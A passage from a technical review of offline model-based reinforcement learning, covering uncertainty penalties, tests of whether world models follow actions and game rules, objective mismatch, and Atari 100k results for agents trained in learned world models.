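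Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured disagreement among three predictors using images of a simulated robot arm pushing a T-shaped block. They trained all three on encodings from the same fixed image network. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual level, but the predictors' disagreement fell by 23%. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

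The researchers traced the failure to the training data. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the arm pushes it, so the current image and the action almost determine the next image. The predictors could therefore predict the next image without learning to account for the block's existing motion, and removing information about that motion from their input barely changed their errors. On the slippery floor, where the block keeps sliding, they all failed in the same way because they didn't account for this motion. Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied set of predictors wouldn't fix this, though they didn't test one.

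The rules of a game normally stay the same between recording and testing, so the slippery floor is a harsher test than most game-playing agents would face. Two of their other results are closer to offline training. When the arm took unusual actions, as an agent does when it tries something new, the position error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. On ordinary actions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by step 15, a common rollout length for Atari agents.

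In Dreamer-style models, rollouts can drift back towards familiar situations. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement between the models captured uncertainty about individual steps but didn't reliably reflect the error that built up over a long rollout. The predicted states moved towards well-recorded regions, where the models agreed again, even as the rollout got further from what would really have happened. The *Counter-Strike* scene that jumped to another part of the map after an unusual action looks like a similar effect. Khan and Šiljak didn't see this drift in their models, where disagreement kept growing, so it may depend on the model's design.

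Disagreement can also rank errors well but greatly underestimate their size. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on recordings of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation of the models' predictions, compared with the 68% expected from a well-calibrated estimate.

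One cause was that the released code feeds the average prediction back to every model after each step, which keeps the models' predictions from diverging. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, the share rose to 33%. A larger λ can correct an estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but here the shortfall grew with rollout length. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on an agent is unknown.

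### Lowering values on generated data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, dropped uncertainty estimates altogether. On the two robot tasks with changed rewards, they had found that MOPO's estimate predicted the model's true error poorly. COMBO instead trains the value network to give lower values to states and actions from rollouts and higher values to those in the recordings. In a simplified setting with a table of values, each update becomes

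Q(s, a) ← usual target − β · [ ρ(s, a) − d(s, a) ] / [ f d(s, a) + (1 − f) ρ(s, a) ]

Here ρ is how often the state and action occur in rollouts, d is how often they occur in the recordings, and f is the share of real data in training. The weight β sets the strength of the correction.

With f = 0.5, a move that never occurs in the recordings loses 2β. A move twice as common in rollouts as in the recordings loses 0.67β, and one twice as common in the recordings gains 0.67β. For a large enough β, the average estimated value at the start of a game is no higher than the true average.

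The rule treats rarely recorded moves as less trustworthy, regardless of how accurate the model is. If the model predicts the result of one unrecorded move correctly and another incorrectly, both moves lose 2β. An exploit can survive if its false gain is larger than 2β.

COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. COMBO also chose β and f without using the real environment, by picking the setting that gave generated data the lowest values relative to recorded data. This makes it a stricter offline test than most.

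### Penalising distance from recorded behaviour

A behaviour prior is a penalty for departing from what the recorded players did. One version, which Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, use to train their starting policy, minimises

L_π = E[ −Q(s, a^π) − λ ln π(a | s) ]

The first term favours actions a^π with a high estimated value, and the second favours the recorded action a. Other versions set a hard limit on the difference between the two policies.

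Suppose every recorded player moved right in a certain position, but the value network rates moving left higher by an amount A. Under this loss, the best policy still moves right with probability λ/A, or always if A is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, the best policy never moves left if A is 0.4, moves left half the time if A is 1, and moves left 90% of the time if A is 5.

The calculation is the same whether the advantage is real or comes from a model error. A behaviour prior needs no estimate of the model's error, but it assumes that the recorded play is worth staying close to. It is also less reliable in states that no recorded player reached, because the "recorded behaviour" there is a network's guess. Kidambi and colleagues argue that such penalties can be too cautious, because they restrict the agent's actions even where the model is accurate.

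### Caution against improvement

All these rules restrict real improvements as well as false ones. A third strategy in the Breakout example is to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around above the wall. This earns 0.45 points per step in both the model and the real game, but few recorded players did it, so its uncertainty is 0.25. The table gives the penalised reward per step.

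| λ | Ordinary play | Exploit | Tunnel | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Exploit |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.325 | Tunnel |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Ordinary play |

The agent learns the tunnel only if λ is between 0.25 and 0.75. To find that range, a researcher has to know which gains are real, and the recordings may not show this.

The guarantees have the same trade-off. MOPO's guarantee is that the learned policy's real return is at least J(π, M) − 2λ ε_u(π) for any comparison policy π, where ε_u(π) is the total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the model. The guarantee is therefore weak if the best policy spends much of its time where the model is uncertain. In MOReL, the return lost by halting depends on how soon the best policy would enter an unknown state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the loss can be as high as 181 if that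 happens at step 10, but only 1.3 if it happens at step 500.

Ni and colleagues give an example where caution prevents any improvement. An agent plays two slot machines for 100 rounds. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The models disagree about ten times as much about the second, so if the penalty for disagreement is large enough, the agent always plays the first, even if the second is much better. Without a penalty, an agent that trains on many differing models and remembers its results learns to try the second machine during the final test and then keep playing whichever pays more. It loses a little reward when the second machine is worse. In a game where one mistake ends the episode, trying things out would do much more harm.

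Caution is most useful when the recorded play is good. In Ni and colleagues' robot benchmarks, their method without a penalty did best on low-quality recordings and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. But Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every offline method, cautious or not, loses return if the best policy needs states and actions that the recordings lack.

### Results on robots and on images

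The MOPO, MOReL and COMBO papers report results on the same 12 datasets of simulated walking robots, where states are short lists of numbers. The averages below are calculated from those results, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert.

| Method | Uses generated states? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | 25.1 |
| Behaviour prior (BRAC-v) | No | 31.4 |
| Lower values for unrecorded actions (CQL) | No | 54.9 |
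| Short rollouts alone (MBPO) | Yes | 23.5 |
| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | Yes | 36.7 |
| Halting on disagreement (MOReL) | Yes | 64.4 |
| Lower values on generated data (COMBO) | Yes | 66.8 |

MOReL and COMBO beat CQL, the stronger of the two offline learners trained on the real recordings alone, but MOPO didn't. The table is only a rough guide to which safeguard works best, because the methods also differ in other ways and the COMBO paper notes that some settings for MOPO and MOReL were chosen using real scores.

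Tests on images are rarer. The COMBO paper compares its method with LOMPO, which penalises uncertainty in a compressed image code, and with a version of MBPO that had no penalty. On four datasets of a walking robot seen through a camera, COMBO averaged 66.1, LOMPO 65.4 and the unpenalised MBPO 45.5. When a robot arm had to open a door, COMBO and LOMPO succeeded every time on mixed recordings, and the unpenalised version never did. On expert recordings alone, COMBO succeeded 96.7% of the time and the other two never did. An uncertainty penalty also helped in the image tests by Sims and colleagues.

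These are still robot tasks. The MOPO, MOReL and COMBO experiments include no game played from the screen, and neither do the 2026 tests of disagreement by Singh and by Khan and Šiljak. Atari agents such as DIAMOND typically use short rollouts, but they keep updating their models with data from real play. Dreamer 4 used a behaviour prior offline in Minecraft, and Ha and Schmidhuber raised the sampling temperature in Doom.

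Measuring disagreement normally requires several models, and the compute they need is one obstacle to using it in such games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts MOPO's penalty to a diffusion world model. It calls training an ensemble of diffusion models "computationally daunting" and instead uses a measure similar to MOReL's.

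## Tests of whether generated states are faithful

An agent's return in the real game is the final test of a world model, but measuring it takes a full training run. Researchers therefore also use tests that need less compute, such as comparing images and checking whether the model predicts the right result for every action an agent could take.

### Picture measures and human judges

The simplest tests compare a generated frame with the recorded frame it should match. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

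PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Errors in small objects hardly affect it. If the only error in a Breakout frame is a missing ball, which is 10 white pixels on a black 160-by-210 screen, the mean squared error (MSE) is 10/33,600 and the PSNR is still a high 35.3 dB.

Other measures track human judgement more closely. Structural similarity (SSIM, higher is better) compares local patterns in the two images. LPIPS (lower is better) compares the features that a trained image network extracts from them. For the Fréchet video distance (FVD), a video network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the real (r) and generated (g) clips:

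FVD = ‖ μ_r − μ_g ‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2 (Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) does not compare each generated clip with the recording it should match, so a model that ignored the player's actions could get a near-perfect score as long as it generated the right mix of clips.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) built GameNGen, a diffusion model that people can play as a version of Doom at 20 frames per second. They first trained an agent in the real game and recorded its play from its first random attempts onwards. They then trained the model to predict each frame from the previous 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play.

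When GameNGen predicted one frame from a real history, its PSNR was 29.4 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 3.4% of the full range and is about the quality of a heavily compressed JPEG. When it continued from its own frames, the rollouts soon drifted from the recordings, mostly because small differences in movement speed added up. Frame-by-frame scores then got worse even though the video still looked like the same scene, so the researchers also measured FVD, which was 114 for 16 frames and 186 for 32.

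Ten people also watched short clips of the model and the real game side by side. They identified the real game 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better than guessing on clips taken after five to ten minutes of continuous generation. The researchers, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds.

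These results are weak evidence of whether an agent could learn in GameNGen. The raters only watched clips, the model doesn't predict rewards, and Valevski and colleagues didn't train an agent in it. They do report that if a player keeps shooting, the model may generate an enemy, because the recorded agent usually shot when enemies were present. A rater would rarely notice this error in a three-second clip, but an agent rewarded for kills could learn to keep shooting to make enemies appear. A stricter test is to let people play inside the model, as Hafner and colleagues did with Dreamer 4.

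Robotics experiments have compared measures of visual quality with success at a task. In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) paired several video models with the same planner, which chose a robot's actions by comparing predicted futures. When the robot had to open a slide on a desk, it succeeded in 10% of attempts with the model that had the best FVD, 4.9, and in 58% with a model that had an FVD of 22.5. Some predictions were sharp but physically impossible, such as a slide that moved by itself. But when the robot had to push an upright block off the table, the three models with the best FVD were also the three most successful.

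Measures of image quality can be informative, but nobody can tell in advance for which tasks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared video models on recognition, question answering, navigation and manipulation, and found that controllability mattered more for success than visual quality.

### Whether the model follows the rules

A more informative test checks whether generated states follow the game's rules. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the fighting game *Street Fighter 3*. A round ends when one fighter's health reaches zero, and a special attack called a super art works only if the fighter's skill meter is full. Models trained only on video and actions broke these rules. In one rollout, a fighter with no health left kept standing and attacking. In another, the player's health ran out and the model showed the player celebrating a win.

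The StatePlay model predicts five numbers along with the video: the timer, both fighters' health and both skill meters. The researchers took the true values for training from the emulator's memory. They compared StatePlay with several earlier models. The strongest of these was ReactiveGWM, which they trained further on the same 10,000 five-second clips as StatePlay.

| Measure | ReactiveGWM | StatePlay |
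|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.376 | 0.378 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.424 |
| Movements that match the command | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Attacks that match the command | 100% | 95.0% |
| Correct mechanics, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.7% | 82.3% |
| Correct mechanics, judged by GPT-5.5 | 59.7% | 78.3% |

StatePlay and ReactiveGWM have nearly the same picture scores, but StatePlay follows the rules 18.6 percentage points more often. ReactiveGWM is slightly better at carrying out commands, so good control over a fighter's movements doesn't guarantee that the right fighter wins.

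The test set had only 100 clips, the judges were AI models, and nobody trained an agent in either model. StatePlay's predicted numbers were off by about 5% of their range on average. An error that size can matter because the rules depend on exact thresholds. For example, a fighter with 3% health can still win, but one with no health has lost. A test of whether a model is suitable for training agents should therefore also count how often it ends a round at the right moment.

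### Why actions that nobody chose matter

Recordings show only what followed the action the player took. Suppose that in one Breakout position, recorded players moved right 98% of the time, moved left 1% of the time, and stayed still 1% of the time. A model that ignores the action and always shows the paddle moving right would be correct on 98% of those recorded steps, but only a third of the time for an agent that tries all three actions equally often.

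*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) defines an error that exposes such a model. It draws the situation h first, and then an action a from a list of candidates, whatever the player did:

E_int = E[ KL( T(· | h, a) ‖ q(· | h, a) ) ]

Here T is the real distribution of outcomes and q is the model's. If the test uses the three actions equally often and each has a different, certain outcome, a model that ignores actions has an error of at least ln 3, or about 1.10. An accurate model has an error of zero.

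Testing whether a model correctly predicts the effects of different actions requires the real outcomes of actions that nobody took. For many games, an emulator can provide these outcomes because it can save a game and restore it exactly. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on four Atari games. Its world models are Python programs that a large language model writes from recorded play. From each saved state, the researchers held every candidate action for 8 frames, or 16 in *Skiing*, in both the real game and the program. They counted a prediction as correct only if the player's character ended at exactly the same pixel position in both.

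They then calculated accuracy both for the chosen action alone and for all the candidate actions. The table compares the results for *Assault*, a shooting game, with those of PoE-World, an earlier system that combines many small programs, each covering part of the game's behaviour.

| Test states | PoE-World, chosen action | PoE-World, all actions | Mind-Studio, chosen action | Mind-Studio, all actions |
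|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings used to build the models | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New recordings of random play | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

PoE-World had perfect accuracy on the recorded actions, but its accuracy across all actions was only 0.33. When the recorded player acted at random, its accuracy on the chosen actions dropped to the same level. In a separate test during live play, its predictions were always correct for "up", correct 32% of the time for "right", and never correct for "left".

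Accuracy is more useful when measured separately for each action, because an average over all actions can hide failures on some of them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a language model that predicted the next state directly, without writing a program, was right 99% of the time when the player did nothing or pressed fire, but never when the player moved left or right.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether more accurate predictions led to better play. A language model used the predictions to plan its moves, and in 44 of 56 comparisons it played at least as well with the more accurate source. They therefore call the accuracy measure a useful proxy, but 28 of the 44 were ties. In the remaining 28 comparisons, the model played better with the more accurate source 16 times and worse 12 times, which is weak evidence that accuracy improves play. The accuracy measure also covers only the player's position,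 not enemies, rewards or endings.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that a recorded action can also mislead the model by carrying extra information about the world. GameNGen, for example, generates phantom enemies because a shot in the Doom recordings was evidence that an enemy was there. Hafner and colleagues guard against a related confusion in Dreamer 4 by hiding the current task from the part that predicts the game, so only the actions can directly influence its predictions.

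Tests of actions the recorded players didn't choose should also cover both common and rare actions. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a paper on driving, builds three sets of alternative movements for the same 150 scenes: common, rare and outside the training data. A game test could do the same with button sequences. Results for the rare sequences matter most if the agent is meant to improve on the recorded players.

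### Hansen and Wang's study of hallucination

The broadest study of these failures is Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026). They use "hallucination" for a generated future that looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with the true actions and rewards. The tasks include robot control, mazes, simple arcade games and 27 Atari games with continuous controls. Following the design of Dreamer 4, they trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

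They distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- **Perceptual:** the model's encoder and decoder change the scene before any prediction takes place. For example, the model may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from the training data.
- **Action-marginalised:** the model generates a plausible future that hardly depends on the action.
- **Scene-diverging:** an impossible event occurs during a rollout, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

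To detect perceptual hallucination, they encode and decode real frames and measure the PSNR. To detect ignored actions, they shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch, so that each frame gets an action from another example:

shuffle ratio = error with shuffled actions / error with the true actions

One test gives the model the wrong actions and checks whether its predictions get worse, as they should if the model uses the actions. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored when the prediction error with wrong actions is less than 1.1 times the error with the correct ones. The test needs only recordings, so it also works offline.

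For rollouts, they compare the model with a baseline that repeats the last real frame:

rollout gain = PSNR of the rollout − PSNR of the repeated frame

A gain of zero or less over the baseline counts as divergence. The baseline can be hard to beat when little on the screen moves. In the Breakout example, a repeated frame shows the ball in its old place and not in its new one, so 20 pixels are wrong and the PSNR is 32.3 dB. A model that erases the ball gets only 10 pixels wrong and scores 35.3 dB, a gain of 3 dB. Beating the baseline is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that the model has kept the objects that matter.

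#### Three warning signals

These tests need the real frames for comparison, which aren't available while an agent explores new situations in imagination. Hansen and Wang therefore also propose three signals that require only the model itself:

- **Round-trip residual:** decode a predicted code ẑ into an image, encode the image again, and measure the difference, ‖ ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ)) ‖. A corrupted scene tends not to survive the round trip.
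- **Flow instability:** measure how much the predicted clean frame keeps changing during the second half of the denoising steps.
- **Inter-seed variance:** generate the next frame several times with different random noise but the same history and action, and measure how much the results differ.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so the researchers divide each one by the typical change between consecutive frames. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each adjusted signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout gain, so higher signals generally went with worse rollouts.

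The next table shows how well each signal separates failures from other cases. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every failure ranks above every non-failure.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Divergent rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
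| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion alone detects divergent rollouts about as well as the three signals do. This is probably because almost no prediction is more accurate than a repeated frame in a still scene, so stillness alone predicts a poor rollout gain. Dividing by motion also makes the signals larger in still scenes, so part of the 0.80 correlation may come from the amount of motion rather than the model's prediction error. The signals have a clearer advantage over motion alone in detecting ignored actions.

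#### The link to coverage

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination come mainly from gaps in the data. On four tasks, they mapped how often each position appeared in the recordings and found the highest round-trip residuals at positions that rarely appeared, especially near the edges of the recorded area.

The training data was also uneven across tasks. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. After further training that sampled all tasks equally often, the average rollout gain rose by 0.88 dB and the shuffle ratio by 0.29, although some of this improvement may come from the extra training.

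*Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) provides similar evidence. It divides a model's space of codes into sectors and measures the share of sectors that the recordings reach. Across four world models, a larger share was associated with lower prediction error, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.83. Valevski and colleagues also trained a version of GameNGen on random play. After three seconds, its PSNR on human play was 16.8 dB, compared with 19.0 dB for the version trained on the agent's recordings. The gap was widest in places at a medium distance from the start.

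By contrast, the number of training frames for a task hardly predicts failures (last row of the table), so a thousand more hours of the same behaviour may do little to fill the gaps.

#### What the study leaves open

The model is small by current standards, and all the tasks are simulated control problems. Many games depend on features these tasks mostly lack, such as inventories, long-term memory or hidden opponents. The 0.80 correlation is also with an image measure, not with an agent's score.

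Hansen and Wang tested how useful the model was for control by using it for planning. At each decision point, a planner compared sequences of 32 actions in the model, carried out the first 16 actions of its chosen sequence in the real environment, and then planned again from the real state. Replanning from real states limits how far the model's errors can mislead the planner, a check that an agent trained on generated states lacks.

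### Better predictions, worse agents

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem behind many of these results. Researchers train a world model to predict well on average over the recordings, but they want a model that leads to a high return, and better predictions need not raise the return.

Average error on the recordings weights each situation by how often it occurs there, but the model needs to be accurate in the situations the trained agent will reach. Suppose one situation makes up 1% of the recordings but 40% of what the agent encounters. Model A has an error of 0.50 in that situation and 0.01 everywhere else, while Model B has an error of 0.03 everywhere. Model A has the lower average error on the recordings (about 0.015, against 0.03) but a much higher average error on what the agent encounters (about 0.21, against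 0.03).

| Average error over | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| The states the agent reaches | 0.206 | 0.030 |

Model A does better than model B in a test on recordings, but its error is about seven times as large in the states the agent reaches.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a running robot. They compared the probability each model assigned to the true next states (its likelihood) with the reward a planner earned using that model. Models with higher likelihood tended to produce higher reward when the test data came from expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of states.

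"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes a deliberate search for a model that predicts well but controls badly. The search started from a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 when used for control, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so the result shows only that one can exist very close to a good model, not how often training produces one.

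One case in Hansen and Wang's results arose without such a search. They trained their model further on different kinds of data from the ten unseen tasks, with 50 recordings per task, and used it for planning. The best possible planning score is 1, and random actions scored 0.118.

| Additional data | Rollout gain (dB) | Shuffle ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
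| Doing nothing | +0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Seeking out likely hallucinations | +3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert play | +2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Without additional data, the model's pictures of the new tasks were far worse than a repeated frame. Training on recordings in which nobody acted improved the rollout gain by about 13 dB but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.163. The shuffle ratio also improved, so it would not have revealed the problem. The planning scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

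Among the five models trained on recordings with real activity, though, better rollouts generally went with better planning. The 2023 review *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls the relationship between model learning and policy optimisation "highly nuanced". A very inaccurate model is usually a bad one, but above some level of accuracy, where the errors occur matters more than their average size.

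Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may also behave in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. They propose training the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the real return. Lambert and colleagues instead gave more weight to training examples near the best course of action. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the best course in advance.

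### A practical series of tests

No single measure covers all these failures, so it makes sense to start with tests that take little time or compute and can rule a model out, and to finish with tests in the real game.

| Test | What it can reveal | Needs the real game? |
|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode held-out frames | Missing or altered objects | No |
| Roll out recorded actions and compare with a repeated frame | Drift and impossible events | No |
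| Shuffle the actions | Ignored actions | No |
| Count missed and false rewards and endings | A wrong learning signal | No |
| Try every action from saved states | Errors on actions that nobody chose | Yes |
| Rank existing policies in the model and in the game | Wrong preferences between policies | Yes |
| Measure the trained agent's real return | Whether training worked | Yes |

Image comparisons are more useful if researchers also score important objects separately, such as the ball and the paddle. Test rollouts should be at least as long as the agent's training horizon. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) meets this standard for policies trained on 16-step rollouts. The predicted position of a ball was off by 2 to 6 millimetres within 16 steps and by 8 to 19 millimetres by step 32. The errors after step 16 matter less because the policy never trains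 on those steps.

Rewards and episode endings are so rare that a model can have high overall accuracy and still predict them badly. Researchers should instead report the share of real rewards that the model misses and the share of predicted rewards that are false. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robotics paper, also scores the model's reward predictions separately from its images.

In a policy-ranking test, researchers run several finished policies in both the model and the real environment. For *ProWorld* (2026), a model of robot tasks, success rates in the model and in reality correlated at 0.95 across 12 policy-task combinations, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. But the fitted line implies that a policy that never succeeds in reality would succeed about 10% of the time in the model. When the training data included no recordings of failures, that figure was 18%.

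The number of sampling steps used to generate frames can also change how a model ranks policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies inside five models. When the number of steps fell from ten to two, the models trained only to reconstruct images no longer ranked the policies correctly, but two other models did. The test should therefore use the same number of steps as the agent's training.

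A model can rank existing policies correctly and still mislead an agent that trains inside it, because existing policies usually learned elsewhere and had no chance to exploit the model's errors. After training, researchers can run the agent in the model again and check whether the warning signals are higher than on the recordings. A sharp rise suggests that the agent has moved to situations where the model is unreliable. Low signals are less informative, because they can also occur where the model is wrong.

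An experiment is not strictly offline if researchers use results from the real game to repair the model or choose between versions. *pico-WAM* (2026), for example, uses a simulator to add the outcomes of unchosen actions to its training data. This made the model better at ranking plans, but its training data was no longer a fixed set of recordings.

The last and most important test is the agent's return in the real game. Researchers should measure it over many games and several training runs, and report it next to the agent's return in the model and the scores of behaviour cloning and an offline learner. A model can do badly on the earlier tests and still produce an agent that scores well in the real game. For example, Ha and Schmidhuber's best Doom agent trained in a model where fireballs changed course in mid-air.

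## Evidence from Atari games

Most of the evidence on agents that learn from generated states comes from Atari games. Many of these agents play well, but nearly all use refreshed-model training, so their scores don't show that a fixed set of recordings is enough to train a good agent. Results are much more mixed in the few experiments where researchers froze the model or fixed the recordings.

### The Atari 100k test

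In the standard test, Atari 100k, an agent may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 real games before researchers measure its score. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Alonso and colleagues note that Atari agents usually train for 50 million steps, 500 times as many. Steps inside a world model don't count toward the limit.

Researchers convert each result to a human-normalised score:

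(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the reference human earns 30.5. DIAMOND, the agent with a diffusion model, earned 132.5, so its normalised score is (132.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 4.5.

The mean over 26 games depends heavily on a few of them. DIAMOND's mean is 1.46, but it beat the human in only 11 games, and Boxing, Krull and Breakout account for nearly half of its total. Many papers therefore also report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. DIAMOND's interquartile mean is 0.64.

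### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Kaiser and colleagues introduced the Atari 100k test in 2019 together with SimPLe, an agent that learned from predicted screens. SimPLe had a mean human-normalized score of 0.33 and outscored the human only in Crazy Climber. Like most of its successors, it kept collecting new data from the real game during training.

DreamerV2 (2020) used about 47 million inputs from real play in its training run, hundreds of times the Atari 100k limit. Its strong results on 55 games showed that an agent can learn to play well from compressed predictions, but not that it can do so with little data.

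The table gives mean scores on Atari 100k. The figures for TWISTER and Simulus are averages of the published scores that Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

| Agent | Year | How it uses a model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Trains in imagination | 0.33 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Looks ahead while playing | 1.94 |
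| IRIS | 2022 | Trains in imagination | 1.05 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Trains in imagination | 1.10 |
| STORM | 2023 | Trains in imagination | 1.27 |
| BBF | 2023 | No world model | 2.25 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Trains in imagination | 1.46 |
| SGF | 2025 | Trains in imagination | 0.88 |
| TWISTER | 2025 | Trains in imagination | 1.62 |
| Simulus | 2025 | Trains in imagination | 1.65 |

The best mean score among the table's agents that train in imagination rose fivefold in six years. But BBF, which learns only from real frames, scored higher than any of them with the same two hours of play. Researchers are still adding new agents. *From Observations to Events* (2026), for example, compares its own agents with DreamerV3 and Simulus on the same test.

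Small differences in the table matter little, because one game can change the mean considerably. TWISTER's published score in Gopher is 22,234, which alone adds 0.39 to its mean. When Lu and colleagues retrained TWISTER, it scored 1,817 in Gopher.

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) designed SGF (*Simple, Good, Fast*) for simplicity, which is why its score is low. They removed the memory network, the discrete codes and the step that rebuilds images. Their model predicts the next compressed code from the last four frames and actions. Training took 1.5 hours per game on one GPU, about a quarter of DreamerV3's time by their estimate. The agent did well in a few games and poorly in most, with a median score of 0.15.

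Robine and colleagues also found some evidence about model errors. They randomly shifted the training images and changed their brightness to make the agent less sensitive to such errors. Without these distortions, the score fell from 12.6 to −20.6 in Pong and from 83.4 to 1.6 in Boxing. Lengthening the rollouts from 10 steps to 15 lowered the Pong score from 14.8 to −0.4. Training the model and the agent four times as much lowered the scores in all five games tested. Learning from a flawed model could explain all three results, but the distortions also affect what the encoder learns, so the cause isn't certain.

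### Did small visual details give DIAMOND its lead?

Alonso and colleagues argue that DIAMOND does especially well in games where small details matter, such as Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner. They attribute the improvement over IRIS to the world model because the two agents learn in similar ways. The last column of the table shows results from one run per game of DIAMOND with one denoising step per frame instead of three.

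| Game | IRIS | DreamerV3 | STORM | DIAMOND | DIAMOND, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 | 6,687 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 | 51 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 | 5,084 |

The results in the first four columns fit the claim. In Asterix, where the IRIS model confused enemies with rewards, DIAMOND scored more than four times as high as IRIS.

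The evidence from the one-step version is less clear. Fewer denoising steps can blur details, so scores should fall most in games where details matter. Scores fell sharply in Breakout and Road Runner, and the mean over the ten games tested fell from 3.05 to 1.96. But the score nearly doubled in Asterix, which has the clearest example of a confusing detail.

The three games also account for only about a third of DIAMOND's lead over IRIS. Much of the rest comes from Krull, Gopher, Crazy Climber, Kangaroo and Boxing. In some games DIAMOND scored far lower than its rivals. In Bank Heist, for example, it scored 20 and STORM scored 641.

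A later agent reached a similar mean score without learning to draw the screen. Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, moved DIAMOND's diffusion process from pixels to a compressed code, and trained the encoder to make the next code, the reward and the end of the game predictable. Training took 38 hours per game instead of 98. They reported the better of two settings for each game, which favours their agent somewhat. The change also affected which games the agent did well in.

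Better visual detail probably helped DIAMOND in some games, but these comparisons don't show that it caused DIAMOND's overall lead. Lu and colleagues later ran a more direct test by changing how well a model drew one important object, the ball in Pong, while leaving everything else alone.

### What happens when the model is frozen

Lu and colleagues first tested how much agents of this kind depend on fresh data. They trained five published agents in the usual way and froze each one's final world model. They then trained a new agent from scratch inside each frozen model, using the same learning method, and tested it in the real game. The new agent had no contact with the real game during training, so it learned offline from the first agent's recordings.

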